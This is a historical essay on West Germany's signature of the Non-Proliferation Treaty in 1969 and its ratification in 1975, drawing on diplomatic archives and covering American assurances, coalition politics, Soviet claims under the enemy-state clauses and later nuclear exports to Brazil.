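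Rogers read the statement when Ambassador Rolf Pauls signed in Washington on 28 November. According to the State Department's *FRG and Swiss NPT Signatures* (1969), he said that the UN Charter gave no right "to intervene by force unilaterally" in West Germany, and that the allies would respond at once to an attack. He reaffirmed the American interpretations of the treaty and ended by quoting Nixon, who had said in April that the commitment to NATO "will remain in force". Pauls had handed Rogers a note stating Bonn's position, and wrote a reference to the note above his signature.

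### How binding were the assurances?

| Assurance | Form | How far it bound Washington |
|---|---|---|
| NATO would continue after 1969 | Statements by Johnson, Rusk and Rogers | Politically only |
| Bonn could leave the NPT if NATO's guarantee changed | American reading of Article X | Bonn could act on it without American consent |
| NATO's nuclear arrangements could stay | Testimony to the Senate in 1968 and 1969 | Firmly, though Moscow never endorsed it |
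| Consultation on nuclear planning | A seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group | Washington had to listen, but the president decided |
| Fuel for peaceful projects | Diplomatic promises, with no secret written agreement | Subject to the inspection rule in Article III |
| Help against nuclear attack | UN Security Council Resolution 255 | Any permanent member could veto action |

The statements on NATO were backed by the North Atlantic Treaty, which was legally binding. It obliges each member to help an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary", but leaves each government to choose the means, including nuclear ones. Nixon promised to keep American troops in Europe at their existing level, and his officials told Roth's delegation that there would be no unilateral cuts, but Congress controlled the money and could have overruled them. The troops were probably a better guarantee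 than any of the texts, because a Soviet attack would have killed Americans from the first day.

Washington conceded nothing by giving the withdrawal assurance, since Article X already lets each party judge for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. The assurance was still useful to Bonn because the United States could not easily object if West Germany left the treaty after NATO collapsed. But without allies, West Germany would have been in a poor position to start building a bomb while facing the Soviet army.

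Resolution 255, which the Security Council adopted on 19 June 1968, was the weakest of the assurances for West Germany. In it the Council recognised that it, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each declared that they would seek such action. This might have been worth something to a country that feared China, but West Germany feared the Soviet Union, which could veto any Council action. Bonn still wanted Moscow to confirm that the resolution applied to West Germany, which it did in February 1969. When Bonn asked for more, the Soviets replied in March that the resolution gave no country special rights and discriminated against none.

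The United States backed away from one of its promises before Bonn signed the treaty. On 13 November 1967, to win Euratom's members over to Article III, it had told them in a secret paper that it would "of course" have to take account of the state of the talks between Euratom and the IAEA before ratifying. In December 1968 a State Department official told the West German embassy that it was hardly realistic to expect Washington to wait for those talks to begin. In March 1969 the department explained that the promise had assumed talks would already be under way, and so had no effect until they were. In a Foreign Office memorandum, *Aufzeichnung des Ministerialdirektors Ruete* (1969), Ruete objected that nobody had mentioned this condition during the long consultations over Article III.

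Ruete advised against insisting on the promise, because that would irritate an administration that had been more understanding than the last one. He suggested instead asking Washington to press the Dutch and others to speed up Euratom's preparations for the talks. The state secretary, Günther Harkort, signed the instruction and passed the file to Brandt, warning that there could be trouble at home because the Foreign Office had cited the American promise to members of the Bundestag. In the October talks Bonn instead got a vaguer promise that Washington would help the negotiations along.

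## Why did Brandt sign in 1969 when Kiesinger had not?

Kiesinger could have relied on most of the American assurances that Brandt had when he signed. But their coalitions differed in what they would accept, and Kiesinger wanted Moscow to drop its claim to a right of intervention in West Germany before he signed, while Brandt signed first and left the claim to separate talks.

### A cabinet that could not decide

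Kiesinger did not reject the treaty on principle. In April 1967 he told the American vice president, Hubert Humphrey, that it was a "serious problem", but he disagreed with conservatives who found it politically unacceptable, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's summary of *US Embassy Bonn Telegram 11806 to State Department* (1967). His complaint was that the Soviet Union had slandered and threatened West Germany for years. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* quotes an American diplomat who could not find one supporter of the treaty among the fifty or sixty top West German politicians and officials. They disagreed about whether staying out would do the country too much harm.

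Strauss thought it could. In his February 1967 letter refusing consent, he had also told Kiesinger that he suspected Brandt of hinting in Washington that West Germany might sign. The day after the treaty opened for signature, he sent Brandt a paper that he said came from "French friends" (*Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Federal Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 1968). It warned that Moscow read the ban on "indirect control" of nuclear weapons so broadly that it could object to any alliance between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state, push Germany towards neutrality and obstruct civilian research.

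Brandt passed the paper to Schnippenkoetter, the disarmament commissioner, and forwarded his answer in *Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Franz J. Strauß* (1968). Schnippenkoetter wrote that the superpowers knew they disagreed about "control" and had been able to agree on the treaty only by leaving the word undefined. An American draft of March 1966 had defined it as the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the decision of an existing nuclear power. In 1967 Bonn asked for this definition in the written interpretations, but Washington feared it would reopen the old quarrel over "access". The Americans gave a shorter definition orally in the NATO Council: "the independent power to use nuclear weapons".

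Schnippenkoetter expected Moscow to apply the ban leniently to states it considered peaceful and strictly to any state it accused of returning to aggression. He rejected the French paper's claim that Moscow opposed all such alliances, since Moscow accepted NATO as it stood. But his memorandum was more useful to Strauss than to Brandt, and in February 1969 the CSU's weekly newspaper, which Strauss edited, printed it in full.

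On 15 July 1968, Brandt urged Kiesinger to sign the treaty (Brandt 1968, *Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*). He argued that nobody would think worse of Brazil, India, Japan or Sweden for hesitating, but that West German hesitation would feed an old mistrust in both East and West. He conceded that the signature might not count for much, but thought that every week of avoidable delay did lasting harm.

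Brandt then answered the arguments for waiting. The American interpretations were already public, and no other hesitant country would declare solidarity with Bonn. The Commission in Brussels had found no conflict between the treaty's aims and Euratom's, provided that the member states declared a reservation about inspection when they signed. Waiting into the autumn would drag the treaty into the election campaign and might break up the coalition. If the government then signed under pressure, nationalists would call it subservient and the East would claim the credit. Brandt wanted to sign in all three depositary capitals, Washington, London and Moscow, by early autumn.

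Erhard Eppler, an SPD deputy, gave the American embassy a similar warning about the election that month and criticised Kiesinger's "hold-back tactics", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *US Embassy Bonn Telegram 14922 to State Department, 'Eppler on NPT'* (1968).

Kiesinger had a strong reason not to sign. In late summer 1968, Strauss told friends in the CSU that he would end the party's joint parliamentary group with the CDU if the government prepared to sign. Without the CSU's 49 deputies, the CDU would have had 196 seats to the SPD's 202, and the SPD could have claimed the chancellorship as the largest party. The evidence for the threat is a handwritten note from September 1968 in the papers of the CSU politician Karl Theodor zu Guttenberg. Strauss may have been bluffing, but in 1976 he did persuade the CSU to leave the joint group, and he backed down only when the CDU indicated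 that it could run against the CSU in Bavaria.

### What would refusal cost?

After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Kiesinger asked the Foreign Office to examine what would happen if West Germany did not sign. On 30 August 1968 Hans Ruete, the senior official handling the treaty, put the question to Grewe at NATO, Schnippenkoetter in Geneva and Helmut Allardt, the ambassador in Moscow. Otto Hauber, an arms control specialist in the ministry, wrote a fourth paper.

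Grewe (1968), in *Consequences of a potential German non-signing of the NP Treaty*, hoped the treaty would fail. He thought it was incompatible with NATO in the long run and would become an "intolerable shackle" once Europeans could afford nuclear defences against missiles. If Bonn's refusal brought the treaty down, he thought, West Germany would face a severe test within the alliance but could survive it by choosing its moment well, such as the disillusionment after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. If the treaty took effect without West Germany, he expected the pressure to sign to continue for years, and Bonn could then reconsider. He hoped Republican senators in Washington would delay ratification and wondered whether Bonn could help bring this about.

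In *Report No. 597 from Swidbert Schnippenkötter, Geneva* (1968), Schnippenkötter considered a milder course, "non-signing", which he took to mean mainly leaving the question open. He judged that the objective damage would be small, though the damage to the atmosphere would be greater. He expected some irritation among American Democrats, stronger feelings in Scandinavia, Canada and the Benelux countries, and louder Soviet propaganda. He thought Bonn could limit the damage by repeating that it wanted no nuclear weapons and by accepting an inspection agreement between Euratom and the IAEA without joining the treaty. Brandt had just told the conference of non-nuclear states in Geneva that West Germany would neither make nor own nuclear weapons, nor seek control over those on its soil, according to the Willy Brandt Biography's *Speech at the Conference of non-nuclear nations in Geneva, 3 September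 1968*. Brandt had not said that West Germany would sign, and Schnippenkötter took the speech's good reception as proof that Bonn could safely wait. He advised the government never to name a date.

Allardt proposed that Bonn sign in London and Washington under certain conditions, and in Moscow only when Soviet behaviour had created the conditions for it. This would have made West Germany a signatory while withholding the signature that Moscow would value most.

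Hauber (1968), in *Note requested by the Federal Chancellor*, expected that refusing to sign would isolate Bonn in NATO and strengthen those allies who saw the alliance partly as a means of restraining Germany. Bonn would keep the theoretical option of a joint nuclear project with a country outside the treaty, but its allies would enforce the 1954 pledge so strictly that it would have less freedom than before. The Soviet Union regarded a West German signature as indispensable to better relations. Suppliers of enriched uranium might not accept a separate inspection agreement, and the other members of Euratom would accuse Bonn of destroying the common nuclear market. Hauber doubted that West Germany could hold out for years without doing itself too much harm.

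Hauber told Ruete that he could find no common ground with the three ambassadors, and the ministry sent both his draft and Schnippenkoetter's to Brandt for a meeting with Kiesinger. The two men disagreed mainly because they made different assumptions about the treaty's prospects. Schnippenkoetter listed ten developments that could make the treaty wither without any West German help, among them a Republican victory and a delay in the Senate. He thought it unrealistic to stay out of the treaty if the rest of the world had accepted it. Hauber assumed that the treaty would take effect, that a Republican Senate would also approve it, and that Italy and the other non-nuclear members of Euratom would join. In that case, he wrote, people would soon see talk of unresolved details as a pretext.

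Events went as Hauber had assumed. Italy signed in January 1969, the US Senate voted in favour that March, and the treaty took effect a year later. But Schnippenkoetter was right that delay would do little harm for a while. Bonn waited fourteen months after his report, and the Nixon administration did not punish it for the delay.

### The enemy-state clauses

In the summer of 1968, opponents of signing began to object that the treaty's preamble refers to the UN Charter. This objection had little to do with nuclear weapons and arose because Moscow was using two articles of the Charter against West Germany.

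Articles 53 and 107 of the UN Charter date from 1945. Article 53 bars regional organisations from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authority, except against states that had been enemies of the Charter's signatories in the Second World War. Under Article 107, nothing in the Charter rules out action against such a state that the responsible governments take or authorise as a result of that war. On a narrow reading, Article 107 protected only the occupation and the other arrangements that the victors had made. The Soviet government read the two articles, together with the Potsdam Agreement of 1945, as giving it a continuing right to intervene if it judged that militarism or Nazism was reviving in West Germany.

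The dispute grew out of Bonn's proposal in March 1966 that West Germany and other countries, including the Soviet Union, exchange formal promises not to use force. Moscow was willing to discuss this but not to give up its rights as a victor. Duckwitz (1969), *Staatssekretär Duckwitz an die Botschaft in Washington*, a cable to Washington, lists four Soviet documents that claimed a right of intervention, from a declaration of January 1967 to a memorandum of 5 July 1968. Bonn relied on Article 2 of the UN Charter, which forbids the threat or use of force against any state.

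Less than seven weeks after the memorandum of July 1968, the Soviet army occupied Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally that had threatened nobody. Moscow's claim to a right to intervene in West Germany no longer looked like propaganda. Soviet troops now stood on the Bavarian border, and *Cablegram from Embassy in Bonn to Department of External Affairs* (1968) reported on 29 August that the crisis had made Germans more anxious about their security. The Western powers declared in September that Moscow had no such right, which helped with deterrence, but only Moscow could withdraw the claim.

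Kiesinger made this his main condition. On 7 January 1969 he told Ambassador Lodge that the Soviet claim was the real "stumbling block" and that all his other objections could be solved with some goodwill. Three days later he said on television that the Russians wanted to treat West Germany as a pariah under an outdated provision while demanding its signature. He put the Soviet claim ahead of the objections about industry, Europe and Euratom that had been argued over for two years. His fear was reasonable so soon after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The objection was also convenient for Kiesinger, who did not want to decide, because few voters would defend the Soviet position and Bonn could not resolve the matter alone.

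Brandt rejected the claim as firmly as Kiesinger but had warned him in July 1968 not to make it a reason for refusing to sign. Doing so, he argued, would revive obsolete articles and show massive distrust of the United States. He also feared that it might weaken West Germany's claim to a peace treaty, probably because the same wartime rights of the four victors kept questions of Germany's borders and unity legally open.

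The Soviet position softened slightly in 1969. On 21 January a Soviet foreign ministry official, Kirill Novikov, told Allardt that the Charter obliged the Soviet Union not to use force against any state, including the Federal Republic. But he added that Articles 53 and 107 and the Potsdam Agreement would remain the basis of relations until there was a peace treaty. Duckwitz found the wording remarkable and asked for American help in getting Moscow to apply Article 2 to West Germany without restriction. In April, according to a telegram, the Polish deputy foreign minister, Józef Winiewicz, told a West German diplomat that the enemy-state clause had only historical value and urged Bonn to sign. Moscow did not describe the clause that way before Bonn signed.

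### The election and the last questions to Moscow

In the West German election of 28 September 1969, the CDU and CSU together won 46.1 per cent, the SPD 42.7, the FDP 5.8 and the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) 4.3. The NPD, whose rise Grewe and Hauber had both mentioned in their papers, fell short of the 5 per cent it needed to enter parliament. Had it won another 0.7 points, the SPD and FDP, with 48.5 per cent between them, would not have had the majority with which they formed the coalition that signed the treaty.

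The FDP's leader, Walter Scheel, agreed to make Brandt chancellor and became foreign minister. Kiesinger's party, still the largest group in parliament, went into opposition. The new government did not need Strauss's support, and both its parties were willing to sign the treaty.

On 28 October Brandt told the Bundestag that his government would sign as soon as it had cleared up the remaining points, "in accordance with the decisions of the last Federal Government". The wording presented signature as the continuation of Kiesinger's policy. Duckwitz put the remaining points to the Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, on 3 November. The record, the Auswärtiges Amt's *Gespräch des Staatssekretärs Duckwitz mit dem sowjetischen Botschafter Zarapkin* (1969), shows that he asked for three Soviet statements:

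- that nobody should obstruct any country's research, development and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes;
- that the cost of inspections should not place special burdens on the countries inspected;
- that Security Council Resolution 255, on help against nuclear attack, applied to West Germany without restriction.

Duckwitz's paper said only that Bonn expected the coming talks on renouncing force to settle the matter of the enemy-state clauses. He did not ask for a statement on them. Tsarapkin noticed that the clauses came first in the paper but last in Duckwitz's remarks, and asked whether this meant anything. Duckwitz said it did not. Tsarapkin could not see what the clauses had to do with either the renunciation of force or the treaty. Duckwitz replied that Bonn wanted to take them out of the discussion of the treaty, and asked for an answer by Thursday, before the Bundestag debated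 the subject.

The Soviet answer came on 6 November and mostly referred to earlier statements, but added that Moscow favoured paying for the inspections out of the IAEA's budget. Ruete told Tsarapkin that the answer met Bonn's wishes on peaceful use. He also said that Bonn had never found the earlier statements on Resolution 255 fully satisfactory, so the cabinet would have to reconsider that point. Brandt signed three weeks later without the assurance that Kiesinger had called decisive, and accepted a weaker one on Resolution 255 than he had asked for.

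The CDU/CSU had submitted its questions about the treaty on 20 October, as the first printed paper of the new Bundestag. According to the Bundestag's *10. Sitzung* (1969), Gerhard Stoltenberg, who had been Kiesinger's science minister, opened the debate for the opposition on 12 November, and Kurt Birrenbach spoke later. The opposition could not stop the government from signing, because signing did not require a vote.

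### The note and the declaration

West German ambassadors signed in London, Moscow and Washington on 28 November, according to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968*, the later bill to approve the treaty. Brandt had recommended all three capitals in 1968, and did not follow Allardt's advice to make Moscow wait. IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020) reports that Ambassador Pauls handed over a declaration with his note in Washington. Küntzel prints both texts.

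| Subject | Bonn's position |
|---|---|
| 1954 pledge | West Germany had already renounced making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and accepted controls |
| Equal treatment | Others must apply the treaty to West Germany as to any other party |
| Use of force | Article 2 of the UN Charter protects West Germany without restriction |
| Security | NATO continues to protect West Germany, and Resolution 255 applies to it |
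| Emergency | If its supreme interests are in danger, Bonn stays free to act under the right of self-defence |
| Europe | The treaty will not hinder European unification |
| Disarmament | The nuclear powers will start the promised negotiations without delay |
| East Germany | Joining the same treaty does not mean recognising the East German state |
| Peaceful use | Nobody may stop research or trade merely by alleging that it could serve weapons |
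| Explosives | The ban covers devices that release a large amount of energy in microseconds, uncontrolled and with shock waves |
| Inspection | Inspectors check nuclear material only, and follow its flow at strategic points |
| Fuel | Euratom's supply contracts stay valid until it has an agreement with the IAEA |
| Competition | The American and British offers to accept inspection are vital |
| Ratification | Bonn will ratify only after Euratom and the IAEA have made an agreement that meets these conditions and is compatible with the Euratom treaty |

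Most of these points repeated demands that Bonn had failed to get into the treaty or had obtained only as American assurances. The point about allegations, for example, addressed Bonn's fear that Moscow would call a civilian project a secret weapons programme. The definition of an explosive device excluded reactors, including fast breeders. None of the points exempted West Germany from an article, so they were interpretations of the treaty rather than reservations. They did not bind Moscow, but Bonn could cite them in a later dispute, and they helped Brandt at home.

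The condition on ratification mattered more in practice, because a signature alone did not make West Germany a party to the treaty. In March 1969, when Kiesinger was still chancellor, the Foreign Office told SPD deputies that the non-nuclear members of Euratom had already agreed to put off ratification until the inspection agreement existed, and to say so when they signed. Kiesinger could have signed on the same condition. This arrangement let Bonn meet the Soviet demand for a signature while keeping something to bargain with in the inspection talks.

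### Did signature open the way to the Moscow Treaty?

On 12 August 1970, less than nine months after West Germany signed the non-proliferation treaty, Brandt signed a treaty in Moscow in which West Germany and the Soviet Union renounced force and accepted the existing frontiers in Europe as inviolable. It was the first major result of Ostpolitik, his policy of settling relations with the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and East Germany. The *Kleines politisches Wörterbuch* (1978), an East German reference book, counts West Germany's signature of the non-proliferation treaty among the conditions for the talks that led to the Moscow treaty. The book followed the official line, but Hauber had said much the same in secret ten years earlier.

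The contacts began before the signature, however. The Bukovsky Archive's *Krupp, KGB & FRG contacts* (2016) contains a KGB report of 9 September 1969 about a meeting in the Netherlands that May. Count Arnim von Zedtwitz, whom the report calls a confidant of Egon Bahr, told a KGB source that the "most sensible" leaders of the SPD wanted new ways to conduct Ostpolitik. Zedtwitz said Bahr had sent him and hoped the Soviet leadership would hear of it, but the report gives only his word for this. On 12 September, with Kiesinger still in office, Moscow sent Bonn a new note about the talks on renouncing force. Ten days later, Brandt promised Gromyko that the next government would sign.

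Soviet leaders linked better relations to the change of government more than to the treaty. On 27 October the premier, Alexei Kosygin, approached Allardt at a Kremlin reception. He said that the change in Bonn could achieve an infinite amount if the new government decided to "cross the Rubicon", and offered to answer any question Brandt might have. Allardt's telegram, published in the same edition as Herbst (1969), *Aufzeichnung von Herbst*, does not mention the NPT, but Kosygin had little reason to bring it up after Brandt's promise to Gromyko.

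Bahr's talks with Gromyko, which began in Moscow on 30 January 1970, dealt mainly with frontiers and the status of East Germany. Schnippenkoetter had predicted this in September 1968, when he wrote that signing could not make up for Bonn's refusal to recognise Poland's western border and the East German state. Hauber was also right that refusing to sign would have blocked progress. Signing removed that obstacle, but Moscow concluded the 1970 treaty because Brandt accepted the frontiers.

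The Moscow Treaty also gave Bonn most of the commitment that Kiesinger had demanded as a condition for signing the NPT. Both sides promised, under Article 2 of the UN Charter, not to threaten or use force against each other. The text does not mention Articles 53 and 107, so Moscow did not formally renounce them, but after that promise it could hardly claim a right to intervene against West Germany. In exchange, Brandt accepted the frontiers, which Kiesinger had not been willing to do.

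Kiesinger had also wanted better relations with the East. The historian Hakkarainen points out that people already called the Grand Coalition's policy the "new Ostpolitik". But on 15 April 1969 Kiesinger told a rally in Ludwigshafen that peace in Europe could not come from Germans bowing to the Soviet demand to perpetuate the status quo. Brandt was prepared to start from the status quo, and he saw the treaty as part of doing so.

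Brandt would probably have signed even without Ostpolitik. He had thought signature almost unavoidable since January 1967, before there was any prospect of a settlement with Moscow, and his letter of July 1968 listed an easier eastern policy last of seven advantages. Yet the letter opened with the credibility of détente, and in the spring of 1969 he pressed less hard for signature when it seemed unlikely to help his party. Ostpolitik better explains why he signed so quickly. He wanted to begin talks in Moscow, and he signed within six weeks of becoming chancellor, without waiting for a fuller Soviet answer on Resolution 255.

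A Christian Democratic chancellor might also have signed in the end. Early in 1969, with Kiesinger still in office, the American strategist Hans Speier wrote in his notes, *Comments on West Germany*, that Bonn would "no doubt" sign after so many American concessions, but that many Germans would go on resenting the treaty. Speier did not explain there how Kiesinger would get it signed. Kiesinger would have had to win over Strauss or risk losing the CSU.

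## What delayed ratification until 1975, and has the renunciation held?

Bonn would not ratify the treaty until Euratom and the IAEA signed an inspection agreement, which they did in April 1973. That wait accounted for three years and four months of the five and a half years between signature and ratification. Parliament then took most of another year, and after that Bonn waited for its Euratom partners, mainly Italy.

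### The eastern treaties come first

Brandt had more urgent business with parliament. His coalition started with a majority of twelve seats but lost deputies over its eastern policy, and in April 1972 the CDU/CSU came within two votes of replacing him. The Moscow treaty and a similar one with Poland passed that May only because most of the opposition abstained. A bill on the NPT would have started a second fight with the same people. Putting it off probably delayed ratification very little, since there was no inspection agreement to put before parliament yet. By the time there was one, Brandt had won the election of November 1972 and had a majority of 46.

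Moscow wanted faster ratification. Alois Mertes, the Christian Democrat who led the opposition to ratification, told the Bundestag that in the spring of 1970 Gromyko had proposed to Egon Bahr in writing that Bonn promise the Soviet Union that it would ratify the NPT as soon as possible (Deutscher Bundestag, *81. Sitzung*, 1974). The Moscow treaty contains no such promise.

### The vote of 20 February 1974

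The government sent the NPT and the inspection agreement to parliament as two separate bills, and its officials answered nearly a hundred questions in four committees. In the foreign affairs committee, the fifteen CDU/CSU members split eight to seven against the NPT. The full Bundestag voted on 20 February 1974. The cabinet was meeting at the same time, and the opposition loudly objected that no minister attended the debate.

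| Group | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| SPD | 209 | 0 |
| FDP | 35 | 0 |
| CDU/CSU | 111 | 90 |
| Total | 355 | 90 |
| West Berlin deputies, counted separately | 15 | 7 |

Strauss voted no. Gerhard Schröder, who as defence minister had wanted to keep the option of defensive nuclear weapons, voted yes. Kiesinger, who as chancellor had put off signing the treaty, did not vote. The inspection agreement passed by 444 votes to none, with one West Berlin deputy voting against.

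The coalition's 244 votes were enough to pass the treaty, so the opposition could vote against it without blocking it. Mertes rejected the charge that his side was voting against a treaty it knew would pass. He said that with a majority, the opposition would have ratified the inspection agreement and suspended work on the NPT.

### The case against

Mertes first objected to the timing. Since 1968 the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia, and it was now arguing with Bonn over the meaning of the eastern treaties and the Berlin agreement. He also doubted that the NPT was achieving its purpose. He counted twelve countries that could build a bomb but had not. Australia, Canada and Sweden had ratified the treaty. Italy, Japan, Switzerland and West Germany had signed without ratifying, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa had not signed. In his view, the treaty therefore bound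 only America's friends and missed the crisis regions where Washington had most wanted it to apply. India tested a nuclear device three months later.

Mertes next objected to the loss of rank. He could accept a system with two classes of state only if the nuclear powers soon negotiated seriously about disarmament, as Article VI required. He did not think the American–Soviet arms agreements of 1972 counted, because they served the two powers' own interests. He also complained that the West had abandoned its principle, held for nearly twenty years, of making security concessions to Moscow only in return for progress on German unity.

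Mertes's main argument was that Moscow could misuse the treaty's ban on direct or indirect "control" over nuclear weapons, a term the treaty did not define. He cited a Soviet memorandum of 21 November 1967 that asked Bonn to renounce making or acquiring nuclear weapons and any direct or indirect "access" to them. Moscow offered to drop the demand if West Germany joined the NPT, and Mertes concluded that it thought the treaty banned access too. This does not necessarily follow, since Moscow may have been willing to settle for less than it first asked. But a Soviet spokesman had also said in April 1968 that NATO's planning committee did not *directly* violate the treaty, which did not rule out an indirect violation.

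On the European option, the minority argued that Moscow could use the treaty against the early steps towards a nuclear-armed European union, whether or not such a union was likely. They also argued that Moscow could treat the treaty as dividing Western Europe, with France and Britain on one side and West Germany, Italy and the smaller states on the other.

The government replied, mostly on legal grounds, that Moscow had never contradicted the American interpretations and so could not honestly challenge them now. A dishonest challenge would give Bonn a political problem that the treaty had not caused. This argument has held up fairly well. Moscow largely left NATO's nuclear arrangements alone until Russia criticized them in 2015. By then the European Union had existed for more than twenty years without being hindered by the NPT, though the EU had no nuclear weapons.

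The government also told the committee that Germany could invoke *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine Adenauer had claimed for his 1954 pledge, if circumstances changed fundamentally. Mertes, who opposed the treaty, was uneasy about this because he thought a democratic Germany had to put keeping treaties first after Nazi Germany had broken them. He conceded that the reminder was still useful, given how much pressure Moscow had put on Bonn to join.

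### The Christian Democrats who voted yes

Karl Carstens, who now led the CDU/CSU deputies, had reportedly advised Kiesinger in 1967 to sink the treaty. He voted for it in 1974 but still disliked it. He called it the classic case of an unequal treaty and recalled Rusk saying that Moscow's only aim in the whole negotiation was the German signature. He said all his party's deputies shared these objections and differed only over what conclusions to draw from them.

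The 111 gave more weight to the inspection agreement, which had eased most of industry's fears. They also valued the government's promise in committee to declare, when it ratified, that the treaty could not obstruct European union at any stage. No partner in NATO or the European Community except France was likely to stay out of the treaty. Carstens thought that rejecting the treaty would now do more harm than approving it, and he blamed the government for forcing the choice at a bad moment. He pointed to Italy, whose parliament was dealing with the inspection agreement first and had put the NPT aside.

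Karl Moersch, the Foreign Office's parliamentary state secretary, argued that Bonn could not safely copy Italy. The United States had kept supplying enriched uranium under an unwritten "rule of reason", over Soviet objections, because it expected the inspection agreement within a reasonable time. Strauss had said in Munich that deliveries would continue even if Bonn rejected the NPT. Moersch answered that the other Euratom countries might refuse to ratify the inspection agreement without the NPT. Bonn would then have to make its own agreement with the IAEA, which would bring back the double inspections it had spent years avoiding.

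The fuel argument was strong in the winter after the oil crisis, and even Mertes's side wanted the inspection agreement. The two camps were divided by their guesses about how the Soviet Union would behave. Kurt Birrenbach, who had raised the European objection in 1967 but now favoured ratification, described the disagreement this way in his report for the debate, which Mertes read out because Birrenbach was ill.

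### Waiting for Italy

The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, approved both bills on 8 March 1974 and rejected a Bavarian motion to send them to mediation. On 6 May Brandt resigned over an East German spy in his office, and Helmut Schmidt succeeded him ten days later. The law approving the treaty is dated 4 June.

Bonn still could not ratify as it wished. Helmut Roth, the Foreign Office's disarmament chief, explained why in a memorandum of 8 May 1974, printed in the same volume as Groll's *Groll an Auswärtiges Amt*. As he read the NPT, the inspection agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of West Germany's ratification. It could take effect only when all seven non-nuclear members of Euratom were ready, so Bonn had to wait for the slowest of them. Italy did not expect to approve the NPT before the end of 1974.

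Roth had two reasons to hurry. Given the American attitude, nobody could guarantee that Euratom's inspections alone would be enough to secure fuel indefinitely. Bonn also wanted to attend the treaty's first review conference, which would open in Geneva in May 1975 to parties only. Another official had warned in March that the United States might use the conference to seek limits on exports of nuclear know-how, especially for enrichment plants.

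On 18 May, ten days after Roth's memorandum, India exploded a nuclear device and called the test peaceful. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. The test made the review conference more important and nuclear exports far more controversial.

West Berlin caused a separate difficulty. The law extended the NPT to the city, and in April 1974 the Soviet Union protested that the treaty touched on security, which the four-power agreement of 1971 reserved to the Allies. Roth expected Moscow to refuse West Germany's declaration on Berlin, and the Foreign Office had planned not to deposit its ratification there if that happened. IALANA lists deposits in Washington and London on 2 May 1975 but none in Moscow, so the Soviet Union, which had most wanted West Germany in the treaty, apparently never received its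 ratification document.

Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands ratified on the same day as West Germany, three days before the conference opened. The inspection agreement took effect in February 1977, more than three months after what Roth had understood to be the deadline, and nobody faced any consequences for the delay.

### What Bonn declared in 1975

The ratification declaration has six points, compared with nineteen in the 1969 statement. It repeats Bonn's positions on disarmament, NATO, peaceful research, fair competition, and the American and British offers to accept inspection. Its language on Europe is firmer. In 1969 Bonn said it was "convinced" that the treaty would not hamper European unification. The ratification declaration states that no provision may be interpreted so as to hamper it, "especially the creation of a European Union with appropriate competences". In March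 1974 an American official had told the West German embassy that Washington was pleased that Bonn agreed with the American interpretation of the European option.

The new declaration left out the use of force, Resolution 255 and the non-recognition of East Germany. The Moscow treaty had dealt with force, and Bonn had made a treaty with East Germany in 1972. A British official had objected that the word "conditions" in the draft might oblige London, as a depositary, to refuse a conditional ratification, and that Moscow could exploit this. The final text instead uses the phrase "the understanding on which" West Germany joins.

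### Eight weeks later, Brazil

On 27 June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil eight nuclear power plants over fifteen years, along with the technology for the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment. *From Bonn with love*, a study based largely on West German and Brazilian archives, puts the value at about 12 billion marks, the largest single export in German history. Brazil had not signed the NPT.

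The study finds mainly domestic motives. Schmidt needed jobs and an economic success after Brandt's fall, and the government expected more than 100,000 new jobs over the fifteen years. The nuclear industry needed customers abroad to compete with American and French firms. Bonn first wanted to sell the gas centrifuges it was developing with Britain and the Netherlands, but both countries vetoed the export. It instead offered the jet nozzle, a German enrichment process not yet proven on a commercial scale. The Foreign Office wanted tighter restrictions than the economics and research ministries did.

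The sale did not break the NPT, because in 1976 Brazil, West Germany and the IAEA agreed on the safeguards that Article III requires for exports. But the treaty did not require Bonn to insist on inspections of Brazil's other nuclear facilities, so Brazil could keep plants it built itself closed to inspectors. Bonn had defended this kind of trade through every draft of the treaty and again in its May declaration.

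Washington reacted first through a group of supplier countries, including West Germany, that had formed after the Indian test to agree on export rules. President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, then pressed Bonn directly to drop the deal. Schmidt kept the contract, but in June 1977, under American pressure, his government said that it would license no further exports of reprocessing plants for the time being.

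The deal's failure did more, because Brazil completed only one of the eight reactors, which started up in 2000, and the jet nozzle process never became commercial. When Brazil's secret military programme came to light at the end of the 1980s, critics in Germany said that the programme had misused West German technology. *From Bonn with love* notes that the military programme had separate institutions and a separate budget. This weakens the charge but does not refute it, because people could have carried knowledge from one programme to the other.

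### The pledge of 1990

The two German states and the four wartime Allies settled the terms of unification in a treaty signed in Moscow on 12 September 1990. In Article 3, both German governments reaffirmed their renunciation of "the manufacture and possession of and control over" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and said that a united Germany would abide by this commitment and the NPT. The treaty also barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany.

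The 1990 treaty went well beyond Adenauer's promise of 1954. The Soviet Union was a party to it, and unlike the NPT, it has no withdrawal clause. The treaty that contained Adenauer's pledge has lapsed because its members dissolved the Western European Union in 2011, so the renunciation now rests on the NPT and the 1990 treaty.

In the 1960s many in Bonn hoped to trade the renunciation of nuclear weapons for reunification. The 1990 treaty that settled the terms of German unity did include the renunciation, but by then Germany was repeating a promise it had kept for decades, and Soviet weakness and West German money had far more to do with Moscow's consent to reunification. When the NPT's first term ended in 1995, Germany supported extending the treaty indefinitely, although Kiesinger's government had pressed for a short term.

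### French aircraft at Nörvenich

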